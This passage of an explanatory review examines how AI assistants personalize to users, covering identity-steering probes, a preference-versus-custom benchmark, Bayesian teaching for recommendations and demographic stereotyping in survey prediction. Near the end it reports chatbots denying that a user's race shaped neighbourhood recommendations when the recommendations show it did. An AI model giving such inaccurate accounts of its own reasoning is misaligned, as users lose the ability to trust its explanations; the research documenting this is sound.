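The scoring doesn't capture another problem with that example. The user had talked about clothing design and other hobbies stereotyped as female, but the printed stories are about woodworking, a birdhouse, a vegetable garden, painting and a model railway station, not clothing design. Gemma used the right pronoun but seems, from this one conversation, to have assumed the wrong interests. Steering towards a stated group may invite stereotypes of that group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that highly explicit identity cues lead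 to stronger personalization bias than implicit ones, and adding "man" to the activations is a highly explicit cue.

For users who hadn't stated a group, the researchers steered towards the probe's "no information" class to try to stop the model from guessing, but the results were poor. With steering, Llama's answers to users with Hispanic-stereotyped interests named that group 42.0% of the time, up from 34.3% without it. For Black-stereotyped topics, steering raised OLMo's mentions of Black people from 32.5% to 43.8%. Gemma did guess gender somewhat less often.

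Neplenbroek and colleagues don't explain the failure. A likely reason is that the probe learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hello, how are you?", so its direction may represent an uninformative opening more than neutrality about the user. Adding that direction also leaves the trace of the stereotyped topics in place. The film experiments removed a direction instead of adding one, which may be why they had more success, although they used different models and a different task. The questions are a further obstacle. To write about the user at a festival "from my culture", a model has to choose a culture, and the only hints are the ones it is supposed to ignore. Asking the user would solve this, but steering towards "no information" doesn't make a model ask.

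### When a preference goes against a custom

A user can also contradict an assumption by saying what they want. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested how models weigh a personal preference against a cultural norm. Each item in their benchmark, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), describes two people in a social situation and asks the model to choose between an action that follows the norm and one that follows the preference. At a dinner in India, for example, guests customarily wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot.

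The researchers took the customs from two existing datasets and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that went against each one. They then varied the countries, ages and genders of the two people, which produced 318,720 versions. Human checkers judged 96% of the preferences in a sample to be plausible.

Models varied widely in how often they chose the user's preference over the norm. In one set of runs, with no instruction about how to weigh the two, GPT-5.4-mini chose the preference in 35.8% of cases, Llama in 33.1%, DeepSeek in 16.0%, Qwen in 13.6%, OLMo in 2.1% and Mistral in 0.02%. Telling the models to balance norms and preferences changed most of these rates by about one percentage point, and DeepSeek's by eight. The exact levels are unreliable, because Llama exceeded 70% in another comparison and OLMo went from 3% to 21% between the two source datasets. Across these set-ups, though,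 Llama and GPT-5.4-mini chose the preference comparatively often, and Mistral almost never did.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made Llama more willing to allow preferences and Mistral less willing. If such training always favoured the average user's expectations, we would expect its effects to be more uniform across models.

The researchers also ran larger versions of the open models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When the guest wanted to start eating and the host preferred the custom, these models sided with the guest only 1.9% of the time. When both wanted to start, the models agreed with them 26.2% of the time, so they still chose the custom in about three cases out of four. There is much less reason to insist on the custom when neither person wants it, though other people at the table might mind.

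### Country and strength of preference

Borah and colleagues found that country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, while age and gender each shifted them by about 1%. Models allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least permissive about Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

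Stereotyping may explain some of this, but the customs also differ. An item about tipping in the United States doesn't test the same thing as one about a religious ritual elsewhere, and the researchers caution that the mix of customs for each country affects the results.

A fairer comparison keeps the situation fixed and changes only where the person with the preference comes from. Models then allowed the preference in 12.2% to 16.7% of cases, and least often when the person was a local. They apparently apply local customs more strictly to locals than to foreigners. The effect is small, but it disadvantages people who are atypical within their own culture, such as a Pakistani who doesn't like a Pakistani custom.

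On average, the models gave no more weight to strong preferences, such as those based on a food allergy, than to low-stakes ones, such as a wish for hot soup. They allowed 23.5% of strong preferences, which covered health, diet, safety, privacy and bodily comfort, and 24.4% of low-stakes ones, which included convenience. However, the researchers assigned these labels by keyword, and strong preferences may come up more often in situations where the custom is also more binding. A test of strength alone would keep the situation the same and change only the reason, from "I'd like to eat now" to "I'm diabetic and have to eat now".

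### Why following the custom is not always an error

The guest in a PACT item is a character in a story, and the model chooses what the character should do. People often ask for advice because they know what they'd like to do but not whether it would offend someone. Telling a guest to wait for the host can be good advice even if the guest is hungry. On a train journey, by contrast, the number of changes usually affects only the traveller.

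People mostly follow customs too. Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of the scenarios and what was socially appropriate. The share who would follow their own preference ranged from 22.9% in the United States to 42.1% in Brazil. Participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, which suggests that people who know a custom best are the least inclined to treat it as a fixed rule. A model that chooses the custom in two thirds of cases therefore behaves much like the participants, but one that always chooses it is more rigid than they are.

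Even Mistral was less rigid when the researchers gave the models the human survey and asked what they would personally do. It chose the preference 42.6% of the time. The order of the options also affects the answers. In a check on this personal question, OLMo chose the custom 42% of the time when it was option A and 88% when it was option B. The main benchmark shuffles the options, which prevents a systematic slant, but the order can still affect individual choices.

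PACT also rules out options a sensible adviser might suggest, such as asking the host or explaining the problem beforehand. Its characters have preferences but haven't decided what to do. By contrast, if a user had decided to eat before the host and asked for help wording a polite explanation, an assistant that wrote a message promising to wait would clearly be making an error.

### Newer models

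No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 as Neplenbroek and colleagues tested theirs, with a stated identity followed by stereotypes that conflict with it. The three models they used have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were already modest when the study came out. PACT covers only one closed commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, which is small.

Model size alone is a poor predictor of the results of such a test. In PACT, the 70-billion-parameter Llama allowed preferences less often than the 8-billion one (29.0% against 33.7%), while a larger Qwen allowed them more often than a smaller one (16.7% against 13.1%). Newer models may well be better at remembering that a user is a man, but this doesn't show whether they would write him a story about clothing design.

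Outsiders can't train probes on closed models because the companies don't share the activations. But outsiders can still ask the questions and record the answers with ordinary access to the chatbot, and Neplenbroek and colleagues have published their conversations and code.

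## Can an assistant learn unusual preferences from a user's choices?

Many people with unusual tastes never tell an assistant about them, but turn down its recommendations and pick something else. That choice is also a contrary signal, though usually weaker than a statement, because people with ordinary tastes sometimes make the same choice. As with a stated age, the signal's strength depends on how often they do.

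### What one choice is worth

Suppose an assistant assumes that 90% of travellers want the cheapest flight and 10% want comfort. These figures are its *prior*, the probability it assigns to each preference before it has evidence from a particular user. A new user then picks an expensive nonstop flight over a cheap one with two stops. Comfort-seekers make that choice 70% of the time, while price-seekers make it 10% of the time, perhaps when they have a meeting to get to.

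Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. The assistant multiplies its earlier odds by the ratio of how often comfort-seekers make this choice to how often price-seekers do. The odds of comfort against price were 1 to 9, and the ratio is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, so the new odds are 7 to 9, which is a probability of 7/16, or about 44%. A second choice of the same kind makes the odds 49 to 9, or about 84%. Changing the probabilities in this way is called *updating*.

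The same choices move the assistant less if it starts from a prior in which comfort-seekers are rarer:

| Comfort-seekers in the prior | After 1 choice | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 84% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 7% | 33% | 78% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 26% | 71% |

If 1% of travellers want comfort, an assistant must see three choices before comfort becomes the more likely explanation. Even an ideal reasoner therefore takes longer to serve people with rare tastes than everyone else. This delay is unavoidable if the assistant can learn only from choices, but it is short. A taste that is ten times rarer requires only one or two more choices.

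A clear statement can remove most of the delay. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 wants as many changes of train as possible, like the woman in Hamburg. Half of these people would say so if asked to describe their ideal trip, and one in 10,000 of the others would say it as a joke or by mistake. The ratio is 5,000, so one such statement raises the probability from 0.1% to about 83%, which is higher than the probability after four choices in the table.

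The avoidable error is failing to update. An assistant might leave its odds unchanged, or it might start from a prior that is far too confident. Suppose each expensive flight a traveller chooses multiplies the odds that they want comfort by seven. An assistant that wrongly assumes only one traveller in 100,000 wants comfort then needs six such choices to change its mind. One that rules comfort out altogether never will, because zero times seven is zero. For the first round or two, these assistants look the same as an ideal one that is still waiting for evidence, so it takes several rounds to tell them apart.

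### Five rounds with 624 travellers

The experiment with simulated travellers that van Steenkiste and Linzen summarise was designed to show this difference. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave each traveller a setting for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. On price, for example, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 0 means indifference and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones, with −0.5 and 0.5 for weaker preferences. Five settings for each of four features make 625 combinations, and the researchers left out the one in which the traveller is indifferent to all four.

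The other 624 count equally, so the test includes many people whose preferences an airline would find unusual. Given the test's design, 490 of the 624 want a longer flight, more stops, a higher price or some combination of these.

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights. The traveller then says whether the recommendation was right and, if not, which flight was. The researchers instruct the assistant not to say it needs more information, so it can't ask clarifying questions. After each round, they test it on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

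For comparison, they wrote a small program that follows Bayes' rule exactly. This ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally probable, removes those who would have chosen differently from the user, and bases its recommendation on the average preferences of the rest.

| Assistant | Right after round 1 | Right after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
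| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 42% | 49% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The three smallest models ended at 37% to 38%, barely better than chance, and most of the others gained little after the first round. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which gained 13 points but still ended 23 points below the ideal. Its gain shows that language models don't always plateau.

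The human figures come from 720 people, who played the assistant for 48 of the travellers. They improved by eight points, more than most of the models, but ended below the three best ones. People also defaulted to choosing by price. In one example, the traveller cared about leaving early and, to a lesser degree, about a short flight, but most participants recommended the cheapest flight in two of the three sets that the paper prints.

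Further tests on the smaller Gemma ruled out some innocent explanations. It was still at 37% after 30 rounds, so it wasn't merely slow to learn. Asking it to think step by step brought it to 39%. It did no better when the researchers described the flights in numbers instead of words.

The researchers also put the ideal assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences into Gemma's prompt, so that Gemma only had to pick a matching flight. It still got just 38% right. When they instead asked Gemma to rate the traveller's preferences and let a program choose the flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. Part of Gemma's apparent failure to update is therefore a failure to act on what it has already inferred, though a user would get the wrong flight either way and couldn't tell which failure caused it.

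### The further from the prior, the worse the service

An average over 624 travellers doesn't show which of them get bad recommendations. Qiu and colleagues suspected that travellers with unexpected tastes got the worst ones, and tested this on the smaller Gemma. They asked the model what it assumed about a traveller's preferences before any interaction. Its answers showed a moderate preference for fewer stops and little preference about anything else. They then measured how far each traveller's real preferences were from those assumptions, on a scale that runs to about 2.

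Accuracy after five rounds fell by about 10.5 percentage points for each additional unit of distance. Gemma's average accuracy was only just above chance, so it probably did worse than random guessing for the most distant travellers. This is plausible because an assistant that keeps offering direct flights to someone who likes stops will be wrong more often than one that chooses at random.

The ideal assistant showed almost no such pattern, but it had the advantage of starting with every taste equally probable, so it treated no traveller as atypical. An ideal assistant with a realistic prior would also take longer to serve some people well, as in the table of flight choices. A better illustration is a single case the researchers traced round by round, in which the traveller's preferences differed sharply from Gemma's assumptions. Both assistants did badly at first, which was unavoidable.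 Over the next few rounds, the ideal one moved towards the traveller's true preferences, while Gemma made avoidable errors by continuing to give high probability to preferences that the traveller's choices had already contradicted.

Gemma scored much higher on simulated travellers with ordinary preferences. The researchers had 500 participants rate their own flight preferences, and most said they liked cheap flights. Gemma was right about 60% of the time for simulated travellers with the preferences these participants reported, compared with 37% for the full set of simulated travellers. But it hadn't learned anything about them. When the test used participants' stated preferences to decide the right answer, Gemma was most accurate at the start and got worse as the rounds went on.

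A company that tests its assistant on a representative sample of customers could see 60% accuracy from the first recommendation and wrongly conclude that the assistant adapts well to people. It could discover the mistake by checking whether accuracy improves over several rounds, or by looking separately at results for customers with unusual tastes.

Real people are also harder to learn from than simulated ones. Participants' choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, even though they had been told to be consistent. Some stated preferences may have been wrong, since people don't always know how much they value an early departure until they see the price. In the flight example, when a comfort-seeker takes the cheap flight once, the odds that they prefer comfort are multiplied by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, which cancels about half the evidence from an earlier expensive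 choice. People's tastes also change, unlike those of the simulated travellers, and all 25 models tested in *HorizonBench* (2026) did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones.

### Training on good guesses instead of right answers

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach the three smallest models to update. They trained the models further on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each traveller, in which the ideal assistant made the recommendations and the models learned to predict them. The researchers call this *Bayesian teaching*. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations with an "oracle", an assistant that knew each traveller's preferences and was always right.

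Training on the ideal assistant's guesses worked better than training on the oracle's right answers. After five rounds, models trained on the guesses were right 76% (Gemma), 75% (Llama) and 68% (Qwen) of the time, against 61%, 62% and 53% for those trained on the right answers. A plausible reason is that nobody could work out the oracle's answer from the conversation in the first round, so a model that copies it learns to answer without evidence. The ideal assistant's guess, even when wrong, makes the best use of what the traveller has revealed so far.

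Mistakes alone don't explain the benefit. When the researchers made the oracle give random wrong answers 40% of the time, Gemma reached only 45%.

They also varied the prior of the assistant that taught the model. Gemma scored 71% when its teacher started from Gemma's own slanted assumptions and 66% when the teacher started from the opposite ones. A bad prior lowered the trained model's score by five to ten points, while the untrained model scored 39 points below the best trained one. For this task at least, learning to update mattered far more than starting from the right guess.

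The training included all 624 travellers, so the final test used new flights but only tastes the models had already been trained on. Results on other tasks partly address this concern. Without further training, the models recommended hotels correctly 59–66% of the time, up from 36–41%. With real products from a shopping website, where the simulated customers wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL, accuracy rose from 43–59% to 69–73%. Training directly on the shopping task would have raised it to just over 80%.

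With the 500 real participants, the trained models improved from round to round, but the untrained ones did not. The trained models also did better than the ideal assistant, which assumes every choice reflects the person's preferences and so can rule out their true preferences after one careless click.

### What the trained models had learned

A model could imitate the ideal assistant without estimating anyone's preferences, for example by learning a shortcut that happens to work for flights. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Gemma's internal activity, using linear probes like those in the experiments on stated identity.

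Gemma trained by Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. From about layer 15 of 42 onwards, the probes could extract rough estimates of the traveller's preferences that resembled the ideal assistant's. Traces of these estimates were weaker in the version trained on right answers and almost absent in the untrained model.

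As with the traces of gender and race, finding an estimate doesn't prove that the model uses it. So the researchers replaced part of the model's activity with a pattern typical of a different user, such as a traveller who likes expensive flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The Bayesian-taught Gemma responded correctly 77% of the time, with the two situations weighted equally. The version trained on right answers did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. The effect required changes across eight layers and more than 30 positions in the text, so the model doesn't seem to store its estimate of the user in a single place.

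Finally, the researchers fed the estimates they had read from each model into the ideal assistant's formula. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, this raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only two points, to 86%. That model already uses nearly everything the probes can find, and its remaining errors come mostly from inaccurate estimates. For the version trained on right answers, agreement rose by nine points, to 78%. It had inferred more about travellers than it used, as had the untrained Gemma, which did better when a program chose the flight.

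The trained model was also more confident than the ideal assistant, giving its preferred flight an average probability of 74%, against 46%. The exact gap depends on how the researchers converted the ideal assistant's estimates into probabilities. Still, a model this confident is less likely to offer an alternative when there is little evidence about an atypical user. When the model was wrong, though, it usually favoured the ideal assistant's second choice over its last choice.

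### How old these models are, and what newer tests add

Qiu and colleagues' paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, but the open models it tested and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 Mini dates from 2025. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same trained models. None of these models was trained to reason at length before answering, and all are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The larger models in the original test did better than the smaller ones, so today's best models would probably beat the figures in the table, but the paper doesn't show how close they would come to 81%.

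*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared two ways of predicting a person's next choice, using a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and real people's choices from seven surveys on subjects such as trains, cars, beer and credit cards. In the first, the model was given the person's earlier choices in its prompt and made the prediction itself. In the second, the model supplied only a starting guess, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and a statistical program updated that guess using the earlier choices.

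On four of the seven surveys, the model's own predictions fell further behind the program's as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, they started lower than the program's and improved about as fast. So the newer model learned from choices in some settings but never did significantly better than the program. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to reduce costs, which may have limited its performance.

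The result that matters most for atypical users is that the model was overconfident. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each of its starting guesses. On the Swiss travel survey, they had to make these ranges about 16 times wider before the program learned from people's choices as fast as it did with a standard wide range. The model's ranges were far too narrow given how little information it had about the travellers. The assistant that puts comfort-seekers at one in 100,000 has the same problem. Even if its arithmetic is perfect, it will take far too long to learn what a person with unusual wishes wants.

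One way to avoid this is to consider several explanations for a user's choices. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes a system that stores multiple hypotheses about the user in plain words, such as that they want concise technical detail or that they want broader explanations. After each choice, the system gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it well, and it can keep an unusual hypothesis until the evidence favours it.

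*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) again tested older models (Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5), but its experiments help to separate inferring what a user is like from acting on that inference. A model saw up to 50 film ratings by one of four types of viewer, with the titles hidden so that it couldn't rely on what it knew about the films. Larger models were better at working out which type of viewer it was, but they weren't reliably better at predicting how that viewer would rate another film. Qiu and colleagues found the same gap in Gemma, and increasing a model's size apparently isn't enough to close it.

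Samanta and colleagues also found that models can update too much. When models were shown a series of tosses of a biased coin, the small ones changed their estimates too little and the large ones often changed them too much. An assistant that overreacts like this might see someone book one expensive flight to reach a funeral and conclude that they always want to travel in comfort. A remedy that only makes assistants more responsive could therefore replace one wrong assumption with another.

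### A test in which stereotypes are useless

Gemma's 60% with ordinary people shows how an assistant can seem to know its users when it is only guessing well. Ratings by other language models, a common way of scoring personalization, have a similar weakness. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. The personalization rating of its answers more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.78.

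Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, removes the benefit of such guesses. It concerns the style of answers, and its evidence is how users write, not what they choose. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their messages, such as enthusiasm, and prefers a certain style of answer, such as a persuasive one. For each run, the researchers draw a new random table that links traits to preferences, and they never show it to the model. Enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion, or have some quite different property, in another.

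To score an answer, another language model rates how strongly the answer shows each style. The benchmark multiplies each rating by the user's preference for that style, which is positive or negative, and adds up the results. The table's entries are as likely to be positive as negative, and they don't depend on the users or their questions. If an answer doesn't depend on the table either, each product averages to zero because the average entry is zero. The expected score is then exactly zero, even if the rating model rates long or polite answers too highly.

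Spohn and colleagues prove this for a model that ignores the user's history. The same reasoning covers a model that reads the history and applies a fixed stereotype, such as that enthusiastic people like enthusiastic replies. Its answers vary from user to user but still don't depend on the table, so the stereotype's gains in some runs cancel its losses in others. To score above zero on average, a method has to learn something about the preferences in that run.

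The researchers let each method learn from the reactions of 4,000 simulated users and then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The most successful method trained a separate classifier to choose one style instruction for the assistant based on a user's earlier messages. With Qwen3.5-27B, a model from 2026, this method's answers were better than the standard ones for 1.79 users for every user for whom they were worse, or about 64% of the users for whom there was a difference. With the right instruction for every user, the ratio would have been 2.88, or 74%, so most of the shortfall came from the classifier choosing the wrong instruction. The ratio rose from 1.52 with one earlier conversation per user to 2.21 with four.

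When the language model itself had to infer the style from examples of similar users, the ratio was only about 1.17, and the older Llama 3.1 showed no gain.

APM shows that a method can learn preferences that contradict every familiar stereotype. But within a run, everyone with the same traits wants the same thing. A successful method learns what enthusiastic writers want from thousands of other people and applies it to the next enthusiastic writer. In effect, it learns a new but accurate stereotype. The benchmark includes no enthusiastic writer whose preferences differ from the rest, so it can't show how the method would treat such a person.

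## Does a demographic profile help an assistant know the individual?

When an assistant has seen little of what a user says or chooses, it can fall back on a demographic profile, such as "57, clerical worker, Europe". This usually makes its guesses a little more accurate on average, because the profile indicates what people like the user tend to think, but it may not help a user who thinks differently from them.

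*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) tested this with 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about topics such as religion, family and trust in government. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions. In the first, they had no information about the respondent. In the second, they received a profile listing the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, they received a conversation of up to five turns in which a simulated user with the same profile asked for career or investment advice.

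### Agreement with the person and pull towards the group

The first of the study's two main measures is agreement between a model's answers and the respondent's own. For each person, agreement is the correlation r(m, h) between the model's 55 answers, m, and the person's real answers, h. The study averages this over all 1,000 people. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that gives everyone the same answers can still score well above 0, because some answers are popular almost everywhere.

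The second measure is the share of users whom the model pulls towards their group's typical answers. For each group, such as people with the same level of education, the researchers took the median answer to each of the 55 questions. A user counts as pulled if the model's answers are closer to these medians than the user's real answers are, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Each user belongs to six groups, one for each item in the profile, and the researchers averaged the results over the six. When they replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the same group, the share was about 50%, which is the human baseline.

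The last column of the table compares the differences between groups in the models' answers with the differences between the real groups. A figure above 1 means the model exaggerated the differences.

| Model | Agreement, no profile | Agreement, profile | Agreement, dialogue (career / investment) | Pulled, profile | Pulled, dialogue | Group differences, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.95 |
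| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.52 |

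With a demographic profile, GPT-5.1's agreement rose slightly, from 0.584 to 0.613, but it pulled 80.8% of users towards the group average, compared with 32.4% with a dialogue. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve agreement by replacing individuals with a group prototype, and that conversation partly undoes this.

They also checked whether the pull was towards each person's own groups and not just towards people in general. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and measured the pull each time. For five of the models, including GPT-5.1, the pull towards people's real groups was reliably stronger than towards shuffled ones on all six attributes.

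### Why the group average may be the best guess

These results show that most of the models used the profile. The profile condition included no other information about the individual, so the results are not evidence that the models ignored any.

Suppose half of a group answers a question with 4 and the other half with 8, and the profile doesn't show which half someone belongs to. An assistant that always guesses 6 is off by 2 every time, so its average squared error is 4. An assistant that copies a random member of the group is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its average squared error is 8. The first assistant pulls 100% of users towards the average, while the second behaves like the human baseline. A careful guesser with only a profile should therefore pull far more than 50% of users towards the average.

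A low share isn't necessarily good either. An assistant that predicted everyone's answers perfectly would score 0%, because its answers would be as far from the average as theirs. But an assistant that answered erratically could also score low. The smaller Llama pulled only 28.0% of users toward the average, yet it had the worst agreement of the seven models when given a profile.

GPT-5.1's results with dialogue need the same caution. Its answers moved away from the group average but no closer to the real person. Agreement fell to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones, both lower than with no information. This isn't surprising, because the simulated users knew the respondents' profiles but not their survey answers. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks whether a certificate in Excel or bookkeeping would raise his pay fastest. The profile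 came from a real respondent, but GPT-5 invented the question, so it adds no information about that respondent's values.

The instructions also differed. In the profile condition, the model was told to act as a chatbot giving personalized responses, while in the dialogue condition the user told it to "assume you are me". This difference in wording may explain some of the difference in results.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Of the four models they tested, three again gave answers further from the group average after a conversation than after a profile. The simulated users are therefore less likely to have caused the effect. However, the researchers report only how far the answers were from the average, not whether they suited the people any better.

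### When the guess about the group is wrong

Guessing the group average is only defensible if the assistant knows that average, and in this respect the last column of the table is more troubling than the pull. An assistant that gave every user their group's true average would score about 1. Four of the models scored between 1.40 and 1.77, which means they exaggerated the differences between groups, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.95 and did not. For Qwen2.5-7B, the profile even lowered agreement, so its users would have been better served if it had ignored their demographics.

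Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a lookup table. For any combination of demographics, the table gives the most common answer among other people with that combination, or with a similar combination if too few people match. On World Values Survey questions, the table predicted 38.8% of individual answers correctly. The models received the same demographics and got between 17.0% and 24.9% right when they had to give a single answer. On a survey of American attitudes, the best model tied with the table at 58.9%. The table had the advantage of using answers from half of the survey's respondents, but the comparison shows how much better than the models' guesses a guess based on a profile can be.

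Chen and colleagues also found that the models exaggerate how much group membership explains. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. Part of this gap is unavoidable for anyone guessing from a profile, since the guesses can't reflect personal differences that the profile leaves out. If the whole profile explained 15% of the real variation and politics explained 10%, politics would account for two thirds of the variation in even the best possible guesses. However, the exaggeration remained when the researchers asked the models for the probability of every answer, a format that can show how much people within a group differ.

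Models can also predict group differences where hardly any exist. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people inkblots and abstract paintings and asked what came to mind. A classifier could tell Republicans from Democrats by their answers 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. When GPT-4o mini predicted what members of each party would see, the classifier could tell the predictions apart 90.4% of the time. People's predictions also exaggerated the difference, but much less, at 65.0%. Both the model and the people making predictions had been falsely told that research had found such differences.

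In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models profiles of people who had judged texts, for example on how offensive they were. The profiles made the models' judgments closer to those of real people in majority groups but further from those of real people in minority groups. An assistant may therefore guess a minority user's views less accurately when the user states their group than when they don't, even if those views are typical of the group.

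### What would show that an assistant ignores the individual

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, came close to testing whether a demographic profile overrides evidence about a person. They turned World Values Survey answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", gave models some of the statements from each of 800 respondents, and asked them to predict others.

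With no information about the person, GPT-4o's predictions were right 54.8% of the time. Demographics alone raised this to 60.3%, about the same as 50 of the person's own statements (60.6%). With 200 statements, it reached 63.5%. Adding demographics to the statements made no statistically significant difference, so there was no sign that a profile made the predictions worse.

But GPT-4o made poor use of what people had said. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have been right 65.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o with 200 facts about the person. A simple statistical method was right 73.7% of the time by finding the respondents with the most similar statements and copying their most common answer. Unlike GPT-4o, it could draw on tens of thousands of other people's answers. A small Llama model trained on such data reached 73.6%, so language models can learn to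 use this evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may use this evidence better without special training.

These are averages over everyone, and most people's statements don't contradict their profile. A decisive experiment would focus on people whose statements do. It might include a young, highly educated European who says that religion is very important in her life. The model would predict her views on questions where devout people and young Europeans tend to disagree, given her profile alone, her statements alone, or both, with the same instructions each time.

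The key comparison is between the assistant's predictions from the statements alone and its predictions from the statements with the profile. The profile could justify some movement towards the group average, because a person's age and education remain relevant after a few statements. A statistical model given the same information would show how much movement is justified. If the assistant moved further than that and its predictions became less accurate, it would be giving the profile too much weight. The experiment should also include people who fit their profile, to check whether longer prompts alone make the predictions less accurate.

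In a similar test with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues added a few of the respondent's own values, such as skepticism of government, to the profile. The share of users pulled towards the group average rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The assistant may have responded to individual evidence by stereotyping more, but it could also have moved closer to the average by becoming more accurate and less erratic. Many of the added values may have been typical of the person's group, and the researchers don't report whether agreement rose as well. They describe the result as preliminary.

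### Recommendations that follow a revealed identity

Predicting survey answers differs from everyday use of an assistant. For *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods, where a demographic guess could affect where someone studies or lives. Some users stated their race, for example with "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, by using a dialect or mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as an organization they volunteered for. The rest gave no indication. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of the people in each recommended place were of the user's race.

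For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, stating their race raised this share considerably. Mentioning something associated with their race raised it consistently but by less, and dialect had little effect. White users got similar recommendations whatever they revealed, because the chatbots' default suggestions already resembled those for white users.

Dialect did affect how the chatbots described their recommendations. All the users had expressed the same transport needs, but the chatbots stressed subway and bus access to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users. This comes closer to overriding what a user said, because dialect is no reason to interpret the same needs differently.

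The researchers also had the users ask whether their race had influenced the recommendations. When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots said yes in at most 7.7% of cases. But the recommendations differed from the default even when the chatbots said no. The neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended were on average 12.5% Black when the user gave no sign of race. For Black users, the average was 17.1% when it said race had played no part and 36.5% when it said race had. Some of the denials may be true, but a user can't tell which, so they are weak evidence, like ChatGPT's explanation of why it couldn't draw Jess Smith's arm.

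A user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" invites the chatbot to consider race, so some of the effect may be welcome. A Black student might be glad to hear about historically Black universities, or might only want the best marine engineering course. None of the invented users rejected a recommendation or asked the chatbot to disregard race, so the study can't show whether the chatbots would have complied.

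### The cue matters as much as the group

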